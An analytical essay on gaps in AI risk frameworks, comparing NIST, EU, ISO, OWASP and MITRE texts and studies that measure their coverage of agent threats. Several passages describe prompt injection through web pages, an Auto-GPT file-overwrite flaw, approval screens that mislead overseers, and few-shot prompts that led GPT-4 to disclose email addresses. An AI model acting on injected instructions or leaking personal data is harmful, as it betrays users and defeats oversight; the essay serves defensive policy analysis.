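# Gaps in AI risk frameworks: agentic tool use, supply-chain tampering, data poisoning and emergent capabilities

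## What AI risk frameworks are and whom they bind

An AI risk framework is a document that sets out how organisations should identify, assess and reduce the risks of artificial intelligence. Some are laws enforced by fines. Others are voluntary standards, policies that AI companies have written for themselves, or catalogues of known attacks compiled by security specialists. The specific measures in a framework are called controls. Examples include checking incoming data, limiting what a program may access and recording who changed what.

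Between 2023 and 2025, governments, standards bodies and companies wrote most of the AI risk frameworks now in use. The typical AI product was then a chatbot or a program that sorted things into categories, such as loan applications by credit risk. AI systems now also carry out work through other software, and they depend on models, datasets and code from many suppliers. Four risks have become more prominent with that change: agents that act through tools, tampering with the components of an AI system, poisoned data, and abilities that nobody predicted.

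### From a trained model to an agent

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is a mathematical function. It takes in a stretch of text and gives, for every word in its vocabulary, the probability that this word comes next (strictly, the units are "tokens", which are words or pieces of words). The function contains billions of adjustable numbers, the model's weights. At the start of training the weights are random, and so are the predictions. The training software then runs through a huge body of text and compares each prediction with the word that actually follows. It measures the error as L = −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the right word. A p of 0.2 gives an error of about 1.6, and a p of 0.5 gives about 0.7. Calculus shows which way each weight would have to move for the error to shrink, and the software moves it a small step in that direction:

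w(new) = w(old) − η · ∂L/∂w

The learning rate, η, sets the step size. The software repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers then train the model further on example conversations, and on tasks where people or programs score the answers, until the text predictor behaves like an assistant.

The model's behaviour comes from its weights, which are numbers in a large file, not from code that a programmer wrote line by line. Changing the training data changes the weights, and anyone who has the file can run, copy or alter the model. Inspecting the weights with present methods does not reliably show what the model will do in every situation.

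A model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers surround it with ordinary software, called scaffolding, which gives the model a list of tools such as a browser, a mailbox, a database or a command line. When the model writes a request for a tool in an agreed format, the scaffolding runs the tool and adds the result to the text. The model reads the longer text and produces the next step, and the loop repeats until the task is complete or a limit stops it. For example, an agent asked to pay a supplier's invoice might search the mailbox, open the invoice, look up the order in the company's database and call the bank's payment service. A mistake along the way can send money to the wrong account, which is a more direct harm than the incorrect text a chatbot might produce.

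The US government's standards agency (the National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST), signals intelligence agency (NSA) and civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) define agents in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) as systems that can interact with an environment, receive information and act autonomously toward a specified goal. An agent typically has at least one generative model, plus scaffolding that equips it with tools. Larger agents may also contain several sub-agents and software to coordinate them. The agencies recommend least privilege for agents, the old security rule that a person or program gets only the access needed for the current task.

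A few more terms recur throughout the frameworks. Data poisoning means placing chosen material in the data a model learns from or retrieves, to change its behaviour. The AI supply chain consists of the outside components that go into an AI system, including model weights, datasets, code libraries and tools. Supply-chain tampering means altering one of those components before the organisation that relies on it puts it to use. A backdoor is behaviour built into a model that appears only when a particular trigger is present, such as an odd phrase in the input. An emergent capability is an ability that developers did not predict from earlier or smaller systems, or from the parts of a larger one. These categories overlap, since an attacker can create a backdoor by poisoning training data, and the finished model can then reach its victims through the supply chain.

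### Management frameworks

The best-known voluntary framework is NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (AI RMF), released on 26 January 2023. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 required NIST to produce it. The framework is meant for all organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems, whatever their size or sector, but none of them has to adopt it.

The core of the AI RMF has four functions. Under "govern", an organisation sets its policies and decides who is responsible for what. Under "map", it works out what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. Under "measure", it tests and tracks those risks. Under "manage", it decides which of them to treat, with what resources, and what to do after a failure. Govern applies across the whole organisation, while the other three can apply to a single system at one stage of its life. NIST divides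 the functions into categories and then into 72 subcategories, each of which describes an outcome. In subcategory 2.7 of "measure", for example, the outcome is that the organisation has evaluated and documented the security and resilience of its AI system. The organisation decides for itself which tests to run and what result is good enough. NIST intended this flexibility because the same text has to serve a hospital, a bank and a software start-up.

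A profile is a supplement that adapts an existing framework to one kind of system. The one that matters most for language models is the Generative AI Profile, also known by its number, AI 600-1, which according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page came out on 26 July 2024. It covers twelve risk areas:

- information or capabilities relating to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
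- confabulation, meaning confident false statements
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias and homogenisation
- the way people and AI systems work together, including over-reliance
- information integrity, which includes disinformation
- information security
- intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- value chain and component integration, NIST's heading for risks from third-party parts

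NIST suggests just over 200 actions for these areas, tied to the subcategories of the AI RMF. An organisation picks those that suit its goals.

NIST has not yet replaced the 2023 text, so an organisation that claims to follow the AI RMF is following version 1.0. The White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed NIST to revise the text and to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In August 2026 a notice on NIST's site still described the revision as in progress, and no news of a release had appeared by early November. NIST also published a concept note in April 2026 for another profile, on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, but the note only announces what the profile will contain.

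The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. Organisations can be certified against it, which they cannot be against the AI RMF. The standard sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments, internal audits and reviews through which a company runs its AI work. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company must justify which of them it applies and which it leaves out. An independent auditor then checks whether the system exists and works as described. The certificate covers how the company manages AI, not whether any given model is safe. No general law requires companies to obtain it, but a customer can make it a contractual duty for a supplier.

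### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. It binds providers, who develop an AI system or model and put it on the EU market under their own name, and deployers, who use a system professionally. A provider based in California or Shenzhen comes under the Act as soon as it sells in the EU.

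Two sets of duties matter here. The first covers high-risk systems, which are AI systems for listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement, and AI that serves as a safety component in products EU law already regulates, such as machinery or medical devices. Their providers must run a risk management process, govern their training data, make sure the system keeps logs, make human oversight possible, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

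The other set concerns general-purpose models, which can serve many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. Providers must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes where training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), must also evaluate the model, including by attacking it, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and intrusion.

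The Act states these duties briefly, and the Code of Practice for general-purpose models adds detail. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, and a provider's duties under the Act are the same whether or not it signs. Signatories can point to the Code as evidence that they comply with the Act, while other providers have to show compliance in some other way.

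The EU has changed the Act's timetable since adopting it, so older summaries of the timetable are now wrong. High-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for regulated products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the first original deadline.

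The rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule. They have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

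Suppose a company sells an agent that screens job applicants and runs on another firm's general-purpose model. The model's developer already answers to the Commission, but the company selling the agent owes none of the high-risk duties before December 2027, even though recruitment is on the high-risk list.

### Developers' own safety policies

The companies that train the most capable ("frontier") models have written risk frameworks for themselves. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That same month, sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul promised to publish such policies. Most of the policies are based on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company commits to stronger safeguards. Each policy applies to the company that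 wrote it, which promises to test its own models and act on the results.

A company can rewrite such a policy whenever it likes, and OpenAI issued a substantially changed second version of its own in April 2025. But having a policy and keeping to it is becoming a legal duty, at least in the EU and California, though companies still largely choose the content. The safety and security chapter of the EU Code requires its signatories to draw up a safety framework and submit it to the Commission. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

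On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *What's In A Name?* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the Accord's four layers of control. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they gain access to systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure that the problems get fixed. The Accord is voluntary, and the signatories wrote only that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

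Arnold & Porter's lawyers think a voluntary text can bind companies indirectly. A company that breaks a public commitment may face a claim for deceptive practices, or action by the securities regulator if it is listed and the departure amounts to a material misrepresentation. Customers can copy the commitment into contracts. Courts and insurers may come to treat it as the measure of reasonable care, which could affect companies that never signed it. Their briefing cites no case in which any of this has happened to an AI developer, so it is better read as a forecast. The reasoning about contracts and reasonable care would apply equally to the AI RMF, which is older.

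### Security catalogues

The frameworks described so far cover how an organisation or developer should behave. Security catalogues describe attacks, and their readers are mostly the engineers who build AI systems and the testers who try to break them.

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2) catalogues attacks on systems that learn from data. NIST published editions in January 2024 and March 2025, and Hamin et al. (2026) released a draft of the next edition, renumbered SP 2400-102, on 9 November 2026. The draft classifies attacks by the type of learning method, the stage of the life cycle at which they take place, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and it also describes mitigations. According to NIST's announcement (NIST, 2026), it concentrates on attacks on agents and indexes them separately. Comments are open until 18 December, so the 2025 edition remains the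 current final text. The catalogue is meant to provide a common vocabulary for other standards to build on, and a company cannot comply with it as it would with a law.

MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, launched it in 2021 and modelled it on ATT&CK, its widely used catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks. ATLAS sorts attacks by tactic (the attacker's immediate goal, such as initial access) and technique (how the attacker achieves it), and links them to case studies. A security team can go through the techniques and consider whether it would notice each one.

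OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit community best known for its ranking of the ten most serious weaknesses in web applications. It published a similar list for language-model applications in 2023, revised it for 2025, and added a separate one for agents in December 2025. The lists are short, and each entry describes a weakness with examples and ways to prevent it, which is probably why developers turn to them first. ATLAS, the OWASP lists and NIST's taxonomy have no legal force of their own.

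| Framework | Purpose | Addressees | Date | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF 1.0 | Organise the management of AI risk | Any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI | January 2023; revision in progress | Voluntary |
| Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1) | Adapt the AI RMF to generative AI | The same organisations | July 2024 | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Set requirements for an AI management system | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI | December 2023 | Voluntary; auditors can certify it; contracts can require it |
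| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Protect health, safety and fundamental rights | Providers and deployers | Duties start December 2027 and August 2028 | Binding, with fines |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Make models transparent and reduce systemic risk | Model providers | Duties since August 2025; Commission's powers since August 2026 | Binding, with fines |
| EU Code of Practice | Spell out how to meet the duties for general-purpose models | Model providers | July 2025 | Voluntary to sign; a way to show compliance with the Act |
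| Frontier safety policies | Tie safeguards to dangerous capabilities | The company that wrote the policy | From September 2023 | Self-imposed; partly backed by EU and California law |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Classify attacks and mitigations | People who build, evaluate or govern AI systems | January 2024 and March 2025; draft of November 2026 | None |
| MITRE ATLAS | Record attackers' tactics and techniques | Security teams | Since 2021 | None |
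| OWASP lists | Rank the most serious weaknesses | Developers and security teams | Since 2023; list for agents December 2025 | None |

### Why US documents now speak of "super intelligence"

Since the autumn of 2026, new US government documents have used "super intelligence", or SI, where older ones have "artificial intelligence". The change comes from Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. It directs federal agencies to replace the old term in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. The order's text, which appears in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, gives the new term the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in an existing statute. Any system that counted as AI under that definition therefore counts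 as SI, however limited its abilities. In AI research, superintelligence has long had a different meaning, a hypothetical system far more capable than any human.

Arnold & Porter point out that the order changes no statute, places no duty on private companies and has no penalty. Trump went further in a post on 8 October, saying that the White House regards anyone who keeps saying "artificial intelligence" as "THE ENEMY". The law could still change, because the President's science adviser has until late November to propose a new statutory definition. If Congress adopted a broader or narrower one, the scope of every law that relies on the present definition would change too.

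Agencies do not have to alter historical documents, so both vocabularies are now in use. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017) had its new title by 30 September 2026, while its menu still listed the "AI Risk Management Framework". New publications follow the order, including the draft attack taxonomy and the ten design tenets for agent identity that NIST issued on 27 October, covered in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.

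The US office that evaluates advanced AI models has changed its name twice. The Biden administration set it up within NIST as the AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. By 12 October 2026, when CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* was published, it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It still evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities, and it has a role in the administration's scheme for testing frontier systems before deployment. The 2024 guidance issued under the Safety Institute's name and the incident practices that CAISSI co-wrote in October 2026 therefore come from the same office.

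## What counts as a gap, and how coverage has been measured

A framework has a gap where it leaves out a risk, or names one without asking for a control that would reduce it. Critics who say that a framework "doesn't cover agents" can mean several quite different things, and the repair depends on which of them is true. Five failings are worth keeping apart:

- **Omission:** the framework never mentions the risk.
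- **Bare mention:** it names the risk but asks for no specific control.
- **Mismatched control:** it asks for a control that doesn't touch the way the harm comes about.
- **Misplaced duty:** the control would work, but the duty falls on someone who lacks the access or knowledge to carry it out.
- **Unchecked duty:** the right party has a sensible duty, but nothing compels them to perform it and nobody looks to see whether they did.

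*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) reviews sixteen frameworks. For example, the 2023 security framework from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has no guidance on prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text that a model reads. This omission matters to anyone who gives an agent access to a mailbox.

NIST's Generative AI Profile does better, since it lists both prompt injection and data poisoning among its information security risks. But Nguyen and colleagues read the Profile as calling for organisations to identify such risks, measure them and give them an owner, without prescribing any engineering to reduce them. A company could follow it by putting a manager in charge of prompt injection and commissioning a test that finds the problem, and still have no instruction about what to change. *Beyond Task Success*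 (2026), a review of research on governing agents, finds that high-level standards of this sort don't specify where in a process to check an approval threshold, how to block an unsafe tool call, or what evidence to keep so that someone can replay a disputed action.

A mismatched control is harder to spot because the framework looks complete. The US Department of Defense's 2025 guide to AI cybersecurity includes integrity checks, which detect altered files. An attacker who plants instructions in a web page for an agent to read alters no files on the defender's machines, so the checks find nothing. Human approval can fail in a similar way. Nguyen and colleagues describe an approval screen that shows "Update customer record" when the action directly changes the production database. The company then has a record of human oversight, although the person who approved the action never saw what it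 would do.

Suppose a rule required every company selling a recruitment agent to check the model's training data for poisoned examples. The check is reasonable, but the duty is misplaced when the seller rents its model from another firm, because the seller has never seen the data and has no right to see it. It can only ask the supplier for assurances and keep a record of the reply.

*Most AI governance doesn't govern*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines the last failing, the unchecked duty. It scores 21 laws, standards, declarations and company policies against 29 risks, from 0 for no mention to 3 for provisions backed by enforcement. The average was 0.64, and only 2% of the scores were 3s, almost all of them for the EU AI Act and the EU's Digital Services Act. One person did the scoring, and the 29 risks include economic and social ones that a security standard has no reason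 to address, so the low average is little evidence about any single document. No voluntary framework scored a 3, largely because a 3 requires enforcement. The table is still useful for comparing documents on the same risks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy averages 2.3 on alignment and control, against 1.3 for the EU AI Act, so it covers those risks in more detail, but Anthropic can rewrite it at will.

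A framework without legal force can still be subject to outside checks. ISO/IEC 42001 certification, for example, is voluntary but requires an independent audit. Frameworks can also lose legal weight. Colorado's original AI Act recognised the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for a legal defence, but the state repealed and replaced that statute in 2026, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), a comparison of the main frameworks.

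### When there is no defence to require

Writing or enforcing a better document could fix any of these five failings, but it can't fix a gap in science, where nobody knows a reliable way to reduce the risk. For example, no test can verify that a downloaded model contains no backdoor, because inspecting a model's weights doesn't reliably reveal its behaviour. Companies therefore couldn't comply with a rule that required this check.

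One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether a competent, well-funded organisation could reduce the risk if it wanted to. If it could, and the framework doesn't explain how or doesn't require it to, the failing is in the framework.

Many cases lie in between. Microsoft researchers developed a technique called spotlighting, which marks outside text with special characters or an encoding so that the model can tell it from its instructions. Nguyen and colleagues report that, in experiments, spotlighting cut the success rate of injected instructions from over 50% to below 2%. A framework could sensibly require a technique like this, but it could not treat the problem as solved. An attacker who sends a thousand messages, each with an independent 2% chance of success, would expect about twenty to work. The remaining risk calls for containment, such as limiting what the agent can reach so that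 a successful attack does less damage. A gap in the science is therefore no reason for a framework to omit the risk. The framework can state that no reliable defence exists and require the organisation to plan for failure.

### The argument from age

Several surveys of agent security argue that the main frameworks can't cover agents because they are too old. None of them sets the argument out in full, but it needs something like four premises:

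- **P1:** The main frameworks were complete before agents came into wide use.
- **P2:** Agents create risks that earlier AI systems did not.
- **P3:** The wording of a framework reaches only the risks that its drafters had in view.
- **P4:** Nobody has since added what was missing.
- **Conclusion:** The main frameworks do not cover the risks of agents.

P1 is roughly right. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) dates the EU AI Act and the AI RMF to before the widespread deployment of agents with lasting memory and the freedom to use tools. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, likewise find a structural gap because the major regulations predate agents as a way of deploying AI. But agents were known before they were widely used. Programs such as Auto-GPT, which let a language model plan tasks and run code,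 appeared in 2023. That year the US national vulnerability database recorded a flaw in Auto-GPT that let an attacker overwrite program files outside the agent's workspace and run their own code. ISO/IEC 42001, the Generative AI Profile and the final text of the AI Act all came later. Their drafters could have known about agents, even if they hadn't seen thousands of companies relying on them.

P2 is the strongest premise. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) lists the relevant differences: agents act on outside systems, choose tools as they go, follow plans in which an early error can spoil every later step, keep memories that an attacker can manipulate, and hand work to other agents in ways that blur accountability.

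The argument depends most on P3, the premise that people making the argument are least likely to state. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* supports P3 by claiming that current frontier safety policies, the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act contain no references to "agent", "agentic" or autonomous AI systems. This claim is too strong. Both the AI RMF and the AI Act describe AI systems as operating with "varying levels of autonomy", and OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework tracked model autonomy as a category of risk. Even where a word is missing, the rule may still apply. For example, a 1970 building regulation that requires fire exits to be kept clear applies to an electric scooter in the corridor, even though its drafters did not have scooters in mind.

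This is the main objection to the argument, and it is a serious one. The AI Act's high-risk list classifies systems by their use, so it covers software that screens job applicants whether that software is a simple ranking formula or an agent that reads CVs and writes to candidates. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent security, reads the Act this way and counts agents as high-risk if they run critical infrastructure, process biometric data, carry out financial transactions or control machinery. Its list is looser than the Act's, which includes credit scoring rather than financial transactions in general, but the reasoning is sound. *Agentic AI Security* (2025) goes further and treats NIST's Generative AI Profile as an existing reference for agent risks, including unverified tool access. That reading is generous, since none of the Profile's twelve risk areas is specifically about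 tools or autonomy.

There is a good reply, though. General wording works where a profession already knows what the words require. A law can tell companies to keep accurate accounts because accountants have agreed on how to do it. Tell a company to make its agent "secure and resilient" and there is much less agreed practice to fall back on. *Beyond Task Success* makes a related point when it says that the practical value of the standards for agents depends on someone translating them into technical controls. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) also accepts that the existing frameworks set objectives, requirements and risk controls, and finds them wanting only because they prescribe no unified model for governing an agent while it runs. (It then offers such a model, so it has an interest in the diagnosis.)

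P4 is true of some texts but not of the field as a whole. The AI RMF is still at version 1.0, but OWASP published its list for agents in December 2025, Singapore's digital regulator issued a framework for agents in January 2026, and NIST started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February. Whether such additions should extend or replace the old frameworks is a separate dispute.

The argument from age mostly fails to show that older frameworks omit these risks, because P3 is false. It is much stronger as an argument that the frameworks merely mention them, since old wording often covers an agent but gives its operator little to act on. A few research groups have tried to count how often this happens.

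### The AI Risk Repository and the problem of grain

Researchers at MIT and elsewhere compiled the AI Risk Repository, a database of AI risks. For its first version, in August 2024, they retrieved more than 17,000 records, found 43 frameworks that classify AI risks, and extracted over 700 risks from them. They sorted these into seven domains, such as privacy and security, and 23 narrower subdomains. MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, CSAIL, reported that the average framework mentioned only 34% of the subdomains. Nearly a quarter of the frameworks mentioned fewer than 20%, and the most comprehensive mentioned 70%.

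Those figures are low partly because they count narrow categories. The repository's own paper, *The AI risk repository* (2024), reports that the average document examined 67% of the seven broad domains, roughly double its coverage of the narrower categories. Any coverage percentage depends on how finely someone has divided up the risks, and there is no natural place to stop dividing.

Many of the repository's "frameworks" are academic papers and industry reports that classify risks, and a paper about the risks of AI in science wouldn't be expected to cover other risks. The 34% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how much an organisation misses by following, say, the AI RMF, but it is better evidence for the modest conclusion that nobody should rely on a single list.

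MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) describes a fourth version of the repository with over 1,700 coded risks and 24 subdomains, and the additions it lists bring the total to 74 frameworks. The original 23 subdomains did not include multi-agent risks, which arise when several AI agents interact, but the current taxonomy does. It was hard to use a checklist built from existing frameworks to find what all of them lacked, at least until newer publications supplied the category.

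### A thousand documents read by a language model

The MIT AI Risk Initiative and CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, used the repository's taxonomy to measure coverage in laws and policies themselves. They drew on AGORA, an archive of laws, regulations, standards and similar documents that CSET maintains. In a pilot, the researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. They chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used it to classify more than 950 documents. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) reports that an update on 9 April 2026 raised the total to over 1,000, based on a snapshot the MIT AI Risk Initiative took on 23 March.

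The model scored each document from 1 to 3 on each of the 24 subdomains. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, a later analysis by Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), gives the scoring rules. A 1 means the document never mentions the risk. A 2 means it mentions the risk briefly, in no more than a few sentences, with no specific measures. A 3 requires an explicit description of measures with clear procedures, typically a paragraph or more. The scale separates omission from brief mention, but it can't detect whether the measures suit the risk or are assigned to the right company, because a detailed paragraph earns a 3 even if it gets both wrong.

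Security vulnerabilities and attacks on AI systems were among the most covered risks, along with lack of robustness, privacy and transparency. AI welfare and rights, multi-agent risks, the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort, concentration of power and environmental harm were among the least covered. Lawmakers therefore appear to have paid attention to attacks on AI but very little to interactions between AI systems.

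The researchers warn that most documents in the archive are American, in English and from the federal government, and that many are proposals that never became law. They also warn that the model tends to falsely identify coverage when a text contains governance-related language, and that a systematic validation is still under way. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* said the high rank of "governance failure" should be disregarded because the model had not understood the category well enough. Six documents is also a small sample for choosing a model to read a thousand.

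These problems don't affect all the results equally. If the model overstates coverage, security's high rank may partly result from that error. The low rank of multi-agent risks is more reliable, because their measured coverage was low even with that bias.

Hung and colleagues looked more closely at 684 US federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026. They separated breadth, the share of documents that mention a risk, from depth, the share of those mentions that reach a 3. For nearly every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mention it cover it in depth. The documents rarely mention multi-agent risks and seldom cover them in detail when they do. Because the group used the same archive and the same kind of scoring, these findings don't independently confirm the earlier result.

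Hung and colleagues' main caveat, which bears directly on the argument from age, is that the archive leaves out laws that apply to everybody. An agent that commits fraud or leaks medical records may therefore break several statutes that aren't in it. They also say that their scores measure attention in documents, so neither heavy nor light coverage proves whether governance is effective.

### Sixteen frameworks against 193 threats

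Nguyen and colleagues, by contrast, used a small number of frameworks and a very long list of threats, all specific to systems in which several agents work together. They work at Crew Scaler, which was applying for non-profit status, and wrote the study in response to a NIST request for information.

They assembled an 86-chapter description of how such systems work, then prompted a generative AI model to go through it and propose threats. The prompts required the model to explain how each threat differed from risks already documented for single models, including those in NIST publications. This produced about 1,700 candidates, which a professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI reviewed for plausibility. The final list has 193 main items in nine categories, such as data leakage, memory poisoning and the exploitation of trust between agents.

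Each of the sixteen frameworks received a score for each of the 193 items, where 1 means minimal guidance, 2 means moderate or indirect coverage, and 3 means a direct and specific mitigation. The work of OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative had the highest overall coverage, at 65.3%.

It would be natural to assume that 65.3% is an average score divided by the maximum of 3. That would be a bad way to report the result, because the scale starts at 1. A framework that was silent on everything would average 1 and so score 33%. A figure of 65.3% would then mean an average of about 1.96, and measured from silence to perfection it would come to

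(1.96 − 1) / (3 − 1) = 0.48, or 48%.

But that isn't how Nguyen and colleagues calculated it. Their 65.3% is the share of items on which OWASP scored at least a 2, which is 126 of 193. Of those, 28 scored 3, so 98 scored 2 and the other 67 scored 1. The average is

(28 × 3 + 98 × 2 + 67 × 1) / 193 = 1.798,

which matches the average they publish. Dividing that by 3 would give 60%. Rescaling it so that silence counts as zero gives (1.798 − 1) / 2, or about 40%. And if the question is on how many threats OWASP offers a direct and specific mitigation, the answer is 14.5%. All of these describe the same scores. The headline figure is legitimate, but it gives as much credit for indirect guidance as for a precise control.

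The same calculation is possible for several other frameworks, including a 2024 toolkit from the US Department of Defense, a framework for agents by two Amazon Web Services researchers (ATFAA-SHIELD), the US Government Accountability Office's (GAO) 2021 accountability framework, and Cisco's A2A Scanner, which deals with one protocol for messages between agents.

| Framework | Items scored 2 | Items scored 3 | Share scored 2 or 3 | Average, with silence as 0% |
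|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Agentic Security Initiative | 98 | 28 | 65.3% | 40% |
| Defense Department generative AI toolkit | 111 | 9 | 62.2% | 33% |
| ATFAA-SHIELD | 114 | 6 | 62.2% | 33% |
| MITRE ATLAS | 83 | 19 | 52.8% | 31% |
| ENISA framework | 96 | 2 | 50.8% | 26% |
| NIST AI RMF, scored together with AI 100-2 | 84 | 10 | 48.7% | 27% |
| GAO accountability framework | 79 | 0 | 40.9% | 20% |
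| Cisco A2A Scanner | 27 | 1 | 14.5% | 8% |

The ranking depends on the measure. The Defense Department's toolkit scores 9 points higher than MITRE ATLAS on the headline figure, but ATLAS has twice as many direct mitigations. Even OWASP averages less than 2, the minimum Nguyen and colleagues expected.

The table also allows a rough test of the argument from age. GAO's framework is from 2021, before ChatGPT, yet it scored a 2 on 79 threats to systems of cooperating agents. ENISA's, from 2023, did better than Google's guide to secure agents, which reached 44.0%. Age alone doesn't determine coverage, and neither does writing about agents by name, as Cisco's narrow tool shows. But GAO has no 3s and ENISA has two. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the GAO framework creates accountability but leaves every technical detail undefined. These results support both the objection that general wording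 reaches new technology and the reply that it does so without a specific control.

The threat list is the first reason to be cautious about these scores. The prompts steered the AI model away from risks that NIST had already documented, so the list is hard for NIST's frameworks to cover by design. The items are plausible attacks, but according to the study they need not correspond to confirmed vulnerabilities or to anything attackers have done. Some concern ordinary cloud infrastructure. No framework covered five of the items, including "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks", a catch-all category for which nobody could write a control.

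Every item also counts the same, so the totals depend on how finely the list divides each category. Injection, among the best-documented attacks on agents, has 7 items, while non-determinism, a model's tendency to respond differently to the same input, has 34. A framework with perfect guidance on injection and nothing else would score 3.6%. The frameworks also scored lowest on non-determinism, with an average of 1.231, and Nguyen and colleagues note that no framework they reviewed has an established set of countermeasures for it. That could well be a gap in the science, in which case the frameworks are being marked down for not requiring countermeasures that don't yet exist.

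The expert review was thin, with one certified professional checking some 1,700 machine-written threats. Scoring then required 3,088 separate judgements (16 × 193), and the study doesn't describe who made them or whether a second person would have agreed. It is a close call whether a general duty of oversight deserves a 1 or a 2 on a given threat, and the headline percentages depend on that distinction.

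There are two smaller problems. The AI RMF shares a score with AI 100-2, NIST's catalogue of attacks, so the 48.7% is weak evidence about the AI RMF alone. The abstract also states that no framework achieves majority coverage of any category, which cannot be true. OWASP averages 2.16 on identity and provenance, and on a scale from 1 to 3, an average above 2 requires more than half of the items to score at least 2. The abstract probably misstates a different finding, about averages across all sixteen frameworks.

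I would not rely on any single percentage here, or on a difference of a few points between two frameworks. The broad pattern that most coverage is indirect, even in the frameworks that do best, is more believable because only a very large scoring error would remove it.

### Why both studies can be right

Security is among the best-covered risks in the MIT and CSET mapping, yet the best framework in Nguyen and colleagues' study directly addresses only about one threat in seven. These findings are compatible because the mapping counts how many documents address a broad risk, while Nguyen and colleagues count how many narrow threats each framework addresses.

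A bill might have one paragraph on security that requires agencies to test their AI systems against attack before use, record the results and fix what they find. Under the MIT rules, that paragraph would score a 3 because it describes measures with clear procedures, and the bill would count as covering security. Scored against the 193 threats, the same paragraph would get a 2 for indirect coverage of some and a 1 for most, because it has nothing specific on threats such as poisoned tool descriptions in a shared registry or forged messages between agents. A thousand such bills would make security the most covered area in the MIT study without adding any 3s to the study of the 193 threats.

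On interacting agents, where the two come closest to asking the same question, they agree that coverage is weak.

Neither study tests whether a control works. Galdon Clavell and colleagues, who work for the audit firm Eticas, show what such a test might look like for one risk, the leaking of personal information. They match this risk to seven frameworks that, they say, require organisations to control it. "Require" is too strong, since the seven include risk catalogues and only the EU AI Act is a law. They then take published test results for an early version of GPT-4. When simply asked for email addresses in its context, the model disclosed none. It disclosed them in 51% of trials after seeing one example of a disclosure, and in 84% after three. The model is long out of date, and Eticas sells audits and keeps most of its grading thresholds private. Still, the seven frameworks would have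 scored the same in a coverage study whether the model disclosed the addresses in 0% of trials or 84%.

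## Agents manipulated through the material they read

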